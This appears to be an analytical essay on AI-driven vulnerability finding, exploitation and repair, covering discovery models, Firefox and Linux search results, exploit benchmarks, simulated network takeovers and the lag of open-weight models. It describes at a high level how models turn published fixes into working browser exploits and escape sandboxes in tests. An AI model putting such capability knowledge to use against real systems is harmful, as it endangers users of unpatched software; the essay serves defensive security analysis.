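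Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year and searchers find a tenth of the hidden ones each year. The number of hidden flaws settles at 1,000, and searchers report 100 a year. Suppose AI then makes the search 20 times faster, raising the discovery rate λ from 0.1 to 2.

| | Hidden flaws | Reports per year, at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 |
| When AI search starts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
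| One year later | 179 | 357 |
| Two years later | 67 | 135 |
| Long run | 50 | 100 |

Engineers would receive about 920 reports in the first year instead of 100, mostly about old flaws. The count would then return to 100 a year, and anyone looking only at reports might conclude that nothing had improved, although the pool of hidden flaws would be 20 times smaller. The average time a flaw stays hidden, 1/λ, would fall from ten years to six months. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a similar equation and also separates a temporary shock from a lasting flow of new flaws.

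The equation removes a flaw from the pool as soon as someone finds it, although real users remain at risk until they install the fix. It can still make Mozilla's caveat more precise. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that as AI writes more of the code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and that bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the ability to find them improves. Harder bugs would mean a lower λ. If λ fell back to 0.1 in the example, the pool would grow back to 1,000. AI could also raise η by helping programmers write more code. If η rose 20-fold while λ stayed at 2, the pool would also return to 1,000, and engineers would face 2,000 reports a year indefinitely.

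Developers can also use AI to lower η by searching new code for flaws before they release it. They can delete old features, which removes any undiscovered flaws in them.

### Records of old software

If a fixed piece of software has a limited pool of flaws, people should find fewer of them as it ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), tested this on four operating-system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Rescorla fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the quarterly counts of the 307 vulnerabilities a public database listed for them, and saw no significant decline in any release. The exponential fit failed for Windows because the data were too irregular. When Rescorla instead grouped flaws from many programs by the year they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in the number found over time.

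Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) went further and called the supply of security bugs "practically inexhaustible". The post noted that if that were true, nobody could improve a product's security after shipping it.

Rescorla's data are too noisy to support such a strong conclusion. In the best exponential fit for FreeBSD, the discovery rate fell by almost two-thirds every three years, but the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate. The pool of vulnerabilities could therefore have been shrinking quickly or hardly at all.

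Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data on one system. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and traced each flaw through the source code's history to find when it had entered. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. (The total here is 86 because the comparison excludes one flaw.)

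The decline was slow. Half of the old flaws reported during the study took more than 2.6 years to be found. The true figure is higher, because this one leaves out flaws still hidden when the study ended. The researchers tried seven statistical models of declining discovery, and only one fitted the data acceptably. It estimated that 68% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 42 flaws undiscovered.

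Neither study measured how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports could have fallen because OpenBSD had fewer flaws left or because researchers lost interest in it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More flaws may have drawn in more people to fix them, or having more people may have led to more fixes. Either way, a count of fixes doesn't show how many flaws are left.

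In a later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. They found that both had fewer known vulnerabilities per line as they aged, but the number in newly added code fluctuated without reliably improving. In terms of the equation, searchers were reducing the stock of old vulnerabilities while programmers kept adding new ones at much the same rate per line.

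The decline in Firefox is less reassuring than it looks. Shi and colleagues could count a flaw as present in 2015 only if somebody had found it by 2020, which they acknowledge makes recent releases look safer than they are. Their figures omit the 20-year-old flaw that Mozilla fixed in 2026, for example, although it was in Firefox throughout their study.

### Easy bugs and hard bugs

In Anderson's example, every bug is equally hard to find. Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models, which follow from that assumption, did not fit OpenBSD's vulnerability data. The natural explanation is that searchers find the easy bugs quickly, then slow down as only harder ones remain.

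Even a small share of hard-to-find bugs makes a large difference. Suppose that 1% of Anderson's million bugs take 100 times as long to find as the rest. After 10 billion hours of searching, about 9,100 bugs remain, nearly all of them hard to find, instead of 45. An attacker who then searches for a billion hours would find about 118 bugs on average instead of 29.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this slowdown by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated extra machines by compressing the time in the recorded runs, so that two machines did in one hour what one had done in two hours. A set of known vulnerabilities that took one machine five hours and 40 minutes to find would take 512 machines less than a minute. But finding each additional bug within the same time limit required multiplying the number of machines, not just adding a few.

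They illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which Google stops finding bugs after running 25,000 machines for a month. It then runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

This pattern appears when bugs vary enormously in difficulty. If ten bugs each take about 1,000 hours to find, ten take 2,000, ten take 4,000, and so on, searchers find roughly ten more each time they double their total hours. This continues until the hardest bugs run out, so the end is hard to predict from the curve. Böhme and Falk's results are thus compatible with a finite pool of bugs, but they can't be used to tell how large it is.

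The results also apply to one kind of search at a time. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. A bug that one tool would almost never hit may be easy for another to find. An AI agent that reads code differs from a fuzzer far more than fuzzers differ from each other, so a burst of finds is likely when people first use agents on heavily fuzzed software, but that doesn't mean the burst will last.

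### Finding the same bug twice

When two teams search the same software separately, the overlap between their finds is a clue to how many flaws remain. Suppose each team finds 100 flaws, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. If it has also found a fifth of all the flaws, the total is about 500. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

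The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams using the same AI model would probably find the same flaws. If 80 flaws appeared on both teams' lists, the estimate would fall to 125, even if the program contained hundreds more that the model could never detect.

Some evidence suggests that AI has increased the overlap. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in April that let customers of an online store complete purchases without paying, and learned that ten other people had already reported it within six weeks. In another case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a kernel flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of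 flaw published it.

We can't use anecdotes like these to estimate how often searchers find the same bug, because people rarely write about a bug that only they found. A flaw that allows free shopping is also easy to recognise. But the cases are hard to reconcile with Anderson's model, in which a bug found by one searcher has only a 1% chance of being among the 10,000 that a much better-funded searcher has found.

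Greater overlap in the bugs that different people find would help defenders in the long run. Rescorla noted that if people always found bugs in the same order, anyone who discovered one could expect others to find it soon. An attacker's secret stock of zero-days would then lose value quickly, because defenders using the same models would find and fix the flaws. Until a known flaw is fixed, however, greater overlap makes it more dangerous, because someone else has probably found it too. Given that ten people had reported the shopping flaw, Anand asks how many others had found it and kept quiet.

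### Spending or intelligence

A dispute in spring 2026 was about whether AI had reduced security to a question of money. Drew Breunig, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), compared security to Bitcoin's proof of work, in which computers compete by doing the most calculations. Breunig based the argument on AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and cost about $12,500. AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew. Breunig concluded that to harden a system, defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them.

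One consequence, Breunig argued, is that shared open-source code becomes more attractive. Many companies can pay to search the same library, while a company that writes its own replacement has to pay for the whole search itself. On the other hand, a widely used library is a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it too. (A recent model of competing hackers also favours openness. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, assume that closed systems cost more to examine and that criminals usually gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do. Criminals are then more willing to pay the extra cost, and more likely to be first to find a closed system's flaws.)

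Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, rejected the comparison to proof of work. A proof-of-work search is guaranteed to succeed with enough computing power, but a model run repeatedly on the same code eventually stops producing new lines of reasoning. After that, Sanfilippo argued, the limit is the model's intelligence, and the winners will be those who get better models first.

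Sanfilippo's example is a bug in how OpenBSD handles network acknowledgements. To find it, a model has to connect a missing check, a number that overflows, and a branch of the code that should be impossible to reach. Sanfilippo tried weaker models and found that they sometimes flagged the missing check or the overflow without understanding why the combination was dangerous. Somewhat stronger models made fewer false claims, so they were less likely to report any bug there. Sanfilippo thinks Mythos Preview was strong enough to understand the real problem.

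Breunig's evidence only weakly supports a claim about hardening. The AISI test measured how far a model got through a 32-step attack. Getting further with a larger budget doesn't show that a model will keep finding new flaws in a browser for as long as someone pays. Sanfilippo's evidence concerns one bug and a few informal trials, but the underlying point is sound. Running a model a million times won't find a flaw it has no chance of recognising, though several thousand runs will probably find one it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recognising each time.

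Even where money does decide, spending slightly more than the attacker is not enough. Return to bugs of widely varying difficulty, with k new ones found each time total search effort doubles. If the attacker searches independently after the defender has finished and fixed everything found, their combined search is as long as one search of Td + Ta hours. The bugs that the attacker adds therefore number about

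k · log₂(1 + Ta/Td).

If k is 10, an attacker who spends as much as the defender can expect to find ten bugs. The defender must spend about 14 times as much as the attacker to reduce that to one bug, and about 140 times as much to reduce it to a one-in-ten chance of finding any. A large company may be able to afford that against a petty criminal, but not against a government. If both sides use the same model and tend to find the same bugs in the same order, the required ratio is much lower, and Breunig's simple rule is closer to right.

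A defender with a better model can remove flaws that attackers can't yet find however much they spend, but the fixes have to reach users before open-weight models catch up.

### New layers of flaws

Each improvement in search tools could reveal a new set of flaws that earlier tools could not find. Firefox may be an example. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and then Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. But part of the increase may have come from a larger search.

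WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a more informative comparison by Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University. A newspaper had reported that Mythos Preview found 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The Arizona team found about 300 with older GPT models. They then organised three GPT models into workflows like those used with Mythos Preview, and the count rose to about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, the count reached about 1,000.

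This complicates Sanfilippo's claim that the model's intelligence sets the limit, since weaker models with better methods found more flaws than a stronger model had. The totals are rough because the team was finding flaws faster than it could investigate and report them, and they don't show how many of the 479 the team had found again. But they suggest that in August 2026 the known methods were still far from exhausting the flaws in the Linux kernel.

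The replenishment equation can describe layers if each has its own λ. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a year of a kind that no tool can detect. After 20 years, 400 have accumulated. When a model can first recognise them, λ rises above zero and a new surge of discoveries begins. If the next model only finds the same kinds of flaws faster, its surge will be smaller, because the previous model has already found most of them.

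Mozilla expects vulnerabilities to run out, because it doubts that future models will reveal entirely new kinds of flaw in code that people designed to be understandable. Its many years of experience with such bugs give its judgement weight, but it is extrapolating from the models available in April 2026. Tony Anscombe, writing in WeLiveSecurity, also thinks that discoveries may peak and then fall, but admits that this could be misplaced optimism.

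Maintainers could test whether vulnerabilities are running out by keeping a frozen copy of their code and searching it with each new model until new finds become rare. If flaws are running out, each model should find fewer new ones than the last, even with a generous search budget. The age of flaws found in the live version would also be evidence, because most should be in recent code once the old flaws have been found. Mozilla was still finding flaws 15 and 20 years old in 2026, so it had not reached that point.

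## Controlled tests of AI at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

Whether AI eliminates hidden flaws or mostly helps attackers depends on how well it can find flaws, turn them into exploits, and repair them. Defenders need to find and repair flaws, while attackers need to find and exploit them, or only exploit them if a published fix has already revealed the flaw.

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared AI's record at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws up to 7 November 2026. They collected about 53,000 sources, had AI agents read and score the most relevant, and reviewed every entry in the resulting timeline themselves. They credit AI with a task only if it works unaided on real software and most of its results hold up. By that standard, agents could find flaws and prove them genuine by mid-2025 and repair them by October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced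 Mythos Preview. The scoring involved a good deal of judgement. When two of the researchers first scored 16 categories by hand, they agreed with the agents on only 10. Agreement rose to 15 after they spelled out their rules.

### Finding flaws

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. According to Lbath and colleagues, one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, later reported 62 flaws to outside maintainers, who had fixed 36 of them by February 2026.

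Organisers who plant flaws know how many there are, so they can count the ones a system misses. Nobody knows the total in real software, so researchers usually measure precision, the share of reported flaws that prove genuine. In June 2025, companies that received 886 reports from XBOW, an automated hacking agent, judged 72% of them genuine. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. In October 2026, a system using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 94.5% precision on one program in live use.

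High precision saves engineers time, but hardening software depends on recall, the share of existing flaws that a search finds. An agent that reported one real flaw and missed a thousand others would have perfect precision but very low recall.

One test that took recall into account gave much lower scores. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026) describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well models find a common flaw in web applications, the failure to check whether a user may see the record they request. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39%, at about $0.17 per flaw found, and the best of three Claude models scored 37%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so an agent that scored 39% without raising any false alarms would have found 24% of the flaws.

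These flaws resemble the one in Saxe's hospital database, where the broken rule may not appear in the code. A memory error is easier to confirm because the program crashes. But Semgrep's result probably understates what the models can do, because GLM-5.2 had only a bare prompt. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said a good harness, the software that directs a model to the right code, made more difference than the choice of model.

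A model tested on old flaws may have read about them in training. CyberGym, for instance, uses real flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai ran that comparison itself, and some of the score could come from memorization.

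In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tried to rule out memorization by using 15 flaws in Fider, a small web application, that its maintainers had fixed after the tested models' training ended. They also cut the agents off from the internet. They ran eight models in the same harness, and the open-weight ones trailed the best closed ones only narrowly. Their company, Hacktron, sells AI security testing and wants to depend less on closed models. Still, the result suggests that open models do more than recall old bugs.

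### From a crash to an exploit

The number of bugs AI finds is a poor measure of how many break-ins are possible, because finding a flaw that crashes a program is often easier than exploiting it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists what can go wrong after the crash: it may give an attacker no useful control, the exploit may work only occasionally, or an exploit that is reliable on a test machine may fail against a real target with its other defences switched on. Market prices reflect this difficulty. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense, which was paying for exclusive, working access, offered up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day and $5–7 million for one that worked on iPhones.

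In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model is given a known vulnerability in Chrome's script engine and must write a complete exploit. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because successes tend to cluster on the easier flaws.

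AI models still fail most attempts at harder tests. Kumari reports that on a separate Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released earlier in 2026, had never succeeded on those tasks. Anthropic also gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into an exploit, which cost $20.40 and took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention.

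Models can succeed on such a benchmark by exploiting a different flaw from the one its designers intended. *GLM-5.3*, a review of that model by the software company noze, reports that in one exploit benchmark the share of successes that used the intended flaw ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the model. That makes the benchmark a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though either kind of exploit could be useful to an attacker.

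### Exploiting published fixes

A fix shows where the flaw is, so exploiting that flaw should be easier than starting from nothing. Anthropic reports that in Xiao and colleagues' study of 18 Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight. The researchers also gave it 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. For eight of these, the model built a complete exploit chain that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

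The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* compares those results with Microsoft's automatic update service, which takes seven days to deliver a patch to 90% of registered devices. Mythos Preview had finished all eight chains before the first device would have installed the fix automatically.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test was closer to a real attack and used a model that anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything after the page loaded. For each version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day that version came out.

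According to Cornelißen's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla publishes security fixes as if they were ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which changes fixed security flaws. It then chose which flaws to exploit and planned the attack without further help.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in as little as 12 hours. This cost roughly $1,000 per version, excluding a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent a total of more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal would also have to pay for some of this preparation, but only once. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

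The six successes were also less independent than they look. Every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second, unpublished flaw that got past Firefox's remaining protections. An open-weight model could therefore use a zero-day in one of the world's most heavily tested programs, which is bad news for hardening. But Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and that single repair removed a step that several attacks had needed.

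The failure against Chrome, after about $100,000 of computing, is weaker evidence than the successes against Firefox, because better instructions might have worked. Ament and colleagues also point to early benchmark data suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model then due out within days, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of task.

### Taking over a simulated network

An attack usually continues after the first computer is exploited, and AISI's 32-step simulation tests these later stages. It contains about 20 machines on four connected networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The Decoder reported that in the first tests in April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.

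By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the whole network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise could be due to chance. AISI also reported that the newer version was the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Breunig's figure of $12,500 for one Mythos Preview attempt is much higher, probably because it ignores the discounts AI companies give when a model rereads the same text. But the cheaper models got less far. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that was seven months older and was not among the best when it was released.

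AISI gives the model a foothold inside the undefended network from the start, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore can't show how often AI would get into a real company or how long it would go unnoticed there. They do suggest that a company with no one watching its network shouldn't expect the number of steps in an attack to stop an intruder. Segmentation and monitoring are largely untested against AI intruders. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 protective measures and found no source reporting a test of any of them against an AI attacker.

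### How long a head start lasts

AI companies can give defenders a head start by restricting a closed model to them, but it lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar capabilities, since nobody can restrict who uses that model. Several groups have tried to measure this delay.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of computer-security skill to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for people with ten years' experience. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lbath and colleagues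 combined twelve benchmarks.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lyptus Research | several | 5.7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | several, on twelve benchmarks | about 8 (range 5.4–10) |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. AISI, for example, found a longer lag on its network simulations than on its short tasks. The lag in AISI's tests had also shrunk, from 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025. Judgements about the lag go out of date quickly. In the summer of 2026, Semgrep's Dennison said no open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but GLM-5.3 came out in August and roughly matched it on ExploitBench.

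Lyptus Research also measured how fast this skill is growing. It defined a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2026 that length was about three hours for the best models, and it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by 5.7 months too, so they could handle tasks about half as long. One closed model went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it had five times as many tokens, so an attacker with an open model could perhaps make up the difference on some tasks by spending more on tokens.

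A defender can't spend the whole head start searching, because users have to install each fix before it ends. Suppose a new closed model lets defenders find hidden flaws at a rate of λ = 2 a year, as in the earlier example of faster search, and an equally good open-weight model follows after L months. If each fix takes r months to write and install, the share of old flaws closed in time is

1 − exp(−λ(L − r)/12),

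or nothing at all if r is longer than L.

| Lag (L) | Time to fix and install (r) | Old flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 1 month | 60% |
| 6.5 months | 3 months | 44% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 15% |
| 6.5 months | 12 months | none |

The rate is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. When fixes take three months, shortening the lag from six and a half months to four removes about two-thirds of the benefit.

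Defenders are in a worse position than the table shows, for two reasons. First, some attackers may get hold of closed models, and they face no lag. Second, an attacker with an open-weight model doesn't need to find a flaw if a public fix reveals it, as the Firefox attacks showed. Each fix therefore uses up some of the defenders' head start unless it reaches users almost as soon as it becomes public, so Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. But defenders get a new head start with every better closed model, so they may always be able to find some flaws that attackers with open models can't.

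### Repairing flaws

To test a repair automatically, researchers usually run the input that triggered the flaw, then the program's ordinary tests. A bad repair can pass both. For the photo gallery that keeps using a picture's address after the picture is gone, an agent might add a check that runs whenever a script deletes a picture. The hostile page no longer crashes the browser, and the gallery still displays photos correctly. But if resizing the window can also discard a picture, the browser will still use the old address when that happens, and the flaw will go unnoticed if nobody has written a test for it. An agent could also suppress the crash without fixing the misuse of memory.

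For this reason, Lbath and colleagues count a repair as correct only if it removes the cause of the flaw without breaking the program, and a maintainer or independent reviewer confirms this. Repairs written by people sometimes fail this standard too. In a 2017 study they cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability.

AI has a mixed record at repairing flaws. On one benchmark, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. On PatchEval, a benchmark of real CVEs, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the vulnerabilities in July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, so open-weight models may be closer to the best closed models at repair than at attack. That would help small software projects that lack access to restricted models.

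Review by maintainers is stricter than testing. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a Trail of Bits programme that sends AI-assisted fixes to open-source projects. They merged every patch submitted by PortGPT, an AI agent, but its task was easier because it adapted existing Linux kernel fixes to older versions.

The best result comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that engineers had reversed only 0.53% of its fixes. Lbath and colleagues take this as the first evidence that AI can repair flaws unaided at an expert level, about a year after agents reached that level at finding them. But a low reversal rate mostly shows that the patches did little visible damage. Engineers reverse a fix when they see it break something, and have no reason to reverse one that merely leaves the flaw in place. Searching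 the repaired code again would show whether the flaws were gone.

A second AI system can check the fixes that an AI agent writes. On one benchmark of real fixes, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time. Suppose agents write 1,000 fixes, of which 800 are correct, and the judge is right 85% of the time about good and bad fixes alike. It accepts 680 good fixes and 30 bad ones, so the share of bad fixes falls from 20% of those written to about 4% of those accepted. But it also rejects 120 good fixes, which somebody has to recover or redo. If the judge uses the same model as the agent, it may well miss the same errors and accept more bad fixes.

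Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple way to put finding and fixing together. The cost of one accepted fix is

(G + V + R + T) / (N · p),

where G is the cost of generating N reports, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing the fixes, T the cost of reviewing and shipping them, and p the share of reports that prove genuine.

Suppose each report costs $1 of model time and an hour of an engineer's work at $100, and each genuine flaw takes eight more hours to repair and ship. If 5% of reports are genuine, about the share that the maintainers of the file-transfer program curl confirmed in 2025, each accepted fix costs $2,820, most of it spent on false alarms. If 90% are genuine, each fix costs $912, and free model time would save only about a dollar of that. Better models have already removed most of the waste in searching, and $800 of the remaining cost is the eight hours of repair,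 review and release.

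## What AI searches found in heavily tested software

Firefox and Chrome are a hard test for any new way of finding flaws because their makers have spent years paying for fuzzing, in-house teams that attack the browser, and reports from outside researchers. Both makers publish their fixes, so their records show roughly how much that testing had missed.

The records may also show whether the flaws are running out. If they are, searches should find fewer and less serious flaws, and outside researchers should mostly report flaws the maker has already found.

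### How Mozilla searches Firefox

In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of flaws it had found in Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs from this work in Firefox 148. According to its account of the project, Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its existing fuzzing system.

The system starts many temporary virtual machines and gives each one a single file of Firefox's source code to search. Engineers choose the files using their judgement and automated signals. In each virtual machine, an agent gets a prompt stating that this part of the code contains a bug and asking for a test case that triggers it. Mozilla doesn't know whether there is a bug, so the agent has to prove that one exists by running the test case and making the browser fail.

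Agents searching different files can find the same bug, so the next step is deduplication, which compares each finding with Mozilla's known bugs. Engineers then rate the new bugs, write and review fixes, test them and ship them in a release. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort in the spring. Mozilla thinks other projects may be able to reuse the search step but not the others, which depend on how each project tests and releases its code.

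In some searches, the agent looks for ways out of the sandbox, assuming that an attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process that displays a web page. To imitate that attacker, the agent may rewrite Firefox code that runs inside this process, and then tries to take control of the main browser process. Fuzzers are bad at finding bugs that allow such an escape.

### What the search found in April

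Mozilla could change models without rebuilding the system. It found 271 flaws with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed them in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A moderate flaw would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated, and a low one might be a harmless crash. Mozilla writes that a single bug of this kind in a hardened program would have been a red alert in 2025.

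The jump from 22 to 271 exaggerates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla later used its own system to find more flaws with Opus 4.6. Mozilla doesn't say how many more it found.

One of the flaws was in how Firefox draws tables. A cell in a web page's table can span several rows, and a value of zero stretches it to the end. Firefox limited ordinary values to fit in 16 bits, which hold numbers up to 65,535, but the zero bypassed that limit. A tiny test page made the number overflow by adding more than 65,535 rows to such a table. Fuzzers had missed this for years, probably because a random test is unlikely to combine that zero with so many rows.

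Other flaws appeared only under conditions that the agent had to create. One required a user to choose a colour from a menu, so the agent modified the menu to simulate the choice. For another, the agent imitated a hostile DNS server (DNS servers translate website names into addresses) and got Firefox to read past the end of a block of memory. Human researchers routinely build set-ups like these, but a fuzzer can't unless somebody programs it to.

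Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April across all its Firefox releases, over 60% more than in all of 2025. It fixed 20 to 30 a month that year, for a total of 258 according to Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*.

Mythos Preview doesn't account for all of the increase. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423 bugs, and Mozilla found another 111 itself, beyond the 271. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models, and a third from older techniques such as fuzzing. Outside reports and older techniques each led to more fixes in April than all sources combined did in an average month of 2025. Mozilla was searching harder with every method, and many of the outsiders were probably using AI too.

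Years of expert testing had therefore missed at least a few hundred flaws in Firefox, though some of the 423 were probably in recent code. Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that automated techniques now cover, as far as Mozilla can tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all the latent bugs. Both statements can be true, because a tool that can recognise every kind of bug may not yet have found every instance.

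### Firefox since April

Mozilla's public CVE lists are hard to compare across the year because, until the autumn, Mozilla grouped many of the memory-safety bugs found by its own staff under shared CVEs. Mynavi News' *「Firefox 152」を試す* (2026) counts 40 CVEs in the June version, for example, but at least four of them were groups that may each have contained dozens of bugs. The July count, in Mynavi News' *「Firefox 153」を試す* (2026), also includes grouped bugs.

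Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each bug. They warn that CVE counts are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

Japanese news sites counted the fixes in the later versions, Firefox 158 through 161. The counts appear in 窓の杜's *「Firefox 158」が正式公開* (2026), Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026), and Mynavi News' *「Firefox 161」を試す* (2026).

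| Firefox version | Released in 2026 | Security fixes listed | How Mozilla listed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | June | 40 | some in groups |
| 153 | 21 July | 63 | some in groups |
| 158 | 13 October | 77 | one by one |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 | one by one |
| 160 | 10 November | 99 | one by one |
| 161 | 24 November | 110 | one by one |

The change in listing could account for the entire apparent rise from June to October. April is a better comparison, because its figure of 423 counts individual bugs. The two October versions fixed 244 bugs, and the November versions fixed 211, including two in a small update that 窓の杜's *「Firefox 160.0.1」が公開* (2026) describes. Both totals are minimums, because Mozilla's index of notices also lists small security updates on 20 October and 3 November.

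By this measure, Mozilla's monthly fixes had fallen by up to half since April but were still about ten times the 2025 average. Mozilla would expect a fall if the old flaws were running out, but April's total also included fixes for a backlog of flaws that a new model had just found.

The number of flaws fixed per version has not declined steadily since October. The four versions came out two weeks apart and fixed an average of 113 flaws each. If fixes arrived independently at a constant rate, each count would usually fall between about 92 and 134. The counts of 77 and 167 are well outside that range, so the number of fixes in a version probably depends on when Mozilla or an outside researcher finishes a large batch of work.

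The share of flaws that Mozilla rated high severity barely changed, from 66% of the 271 that Mythos Preview found in the spring to 65% (108 of 167) in Firefox 159.

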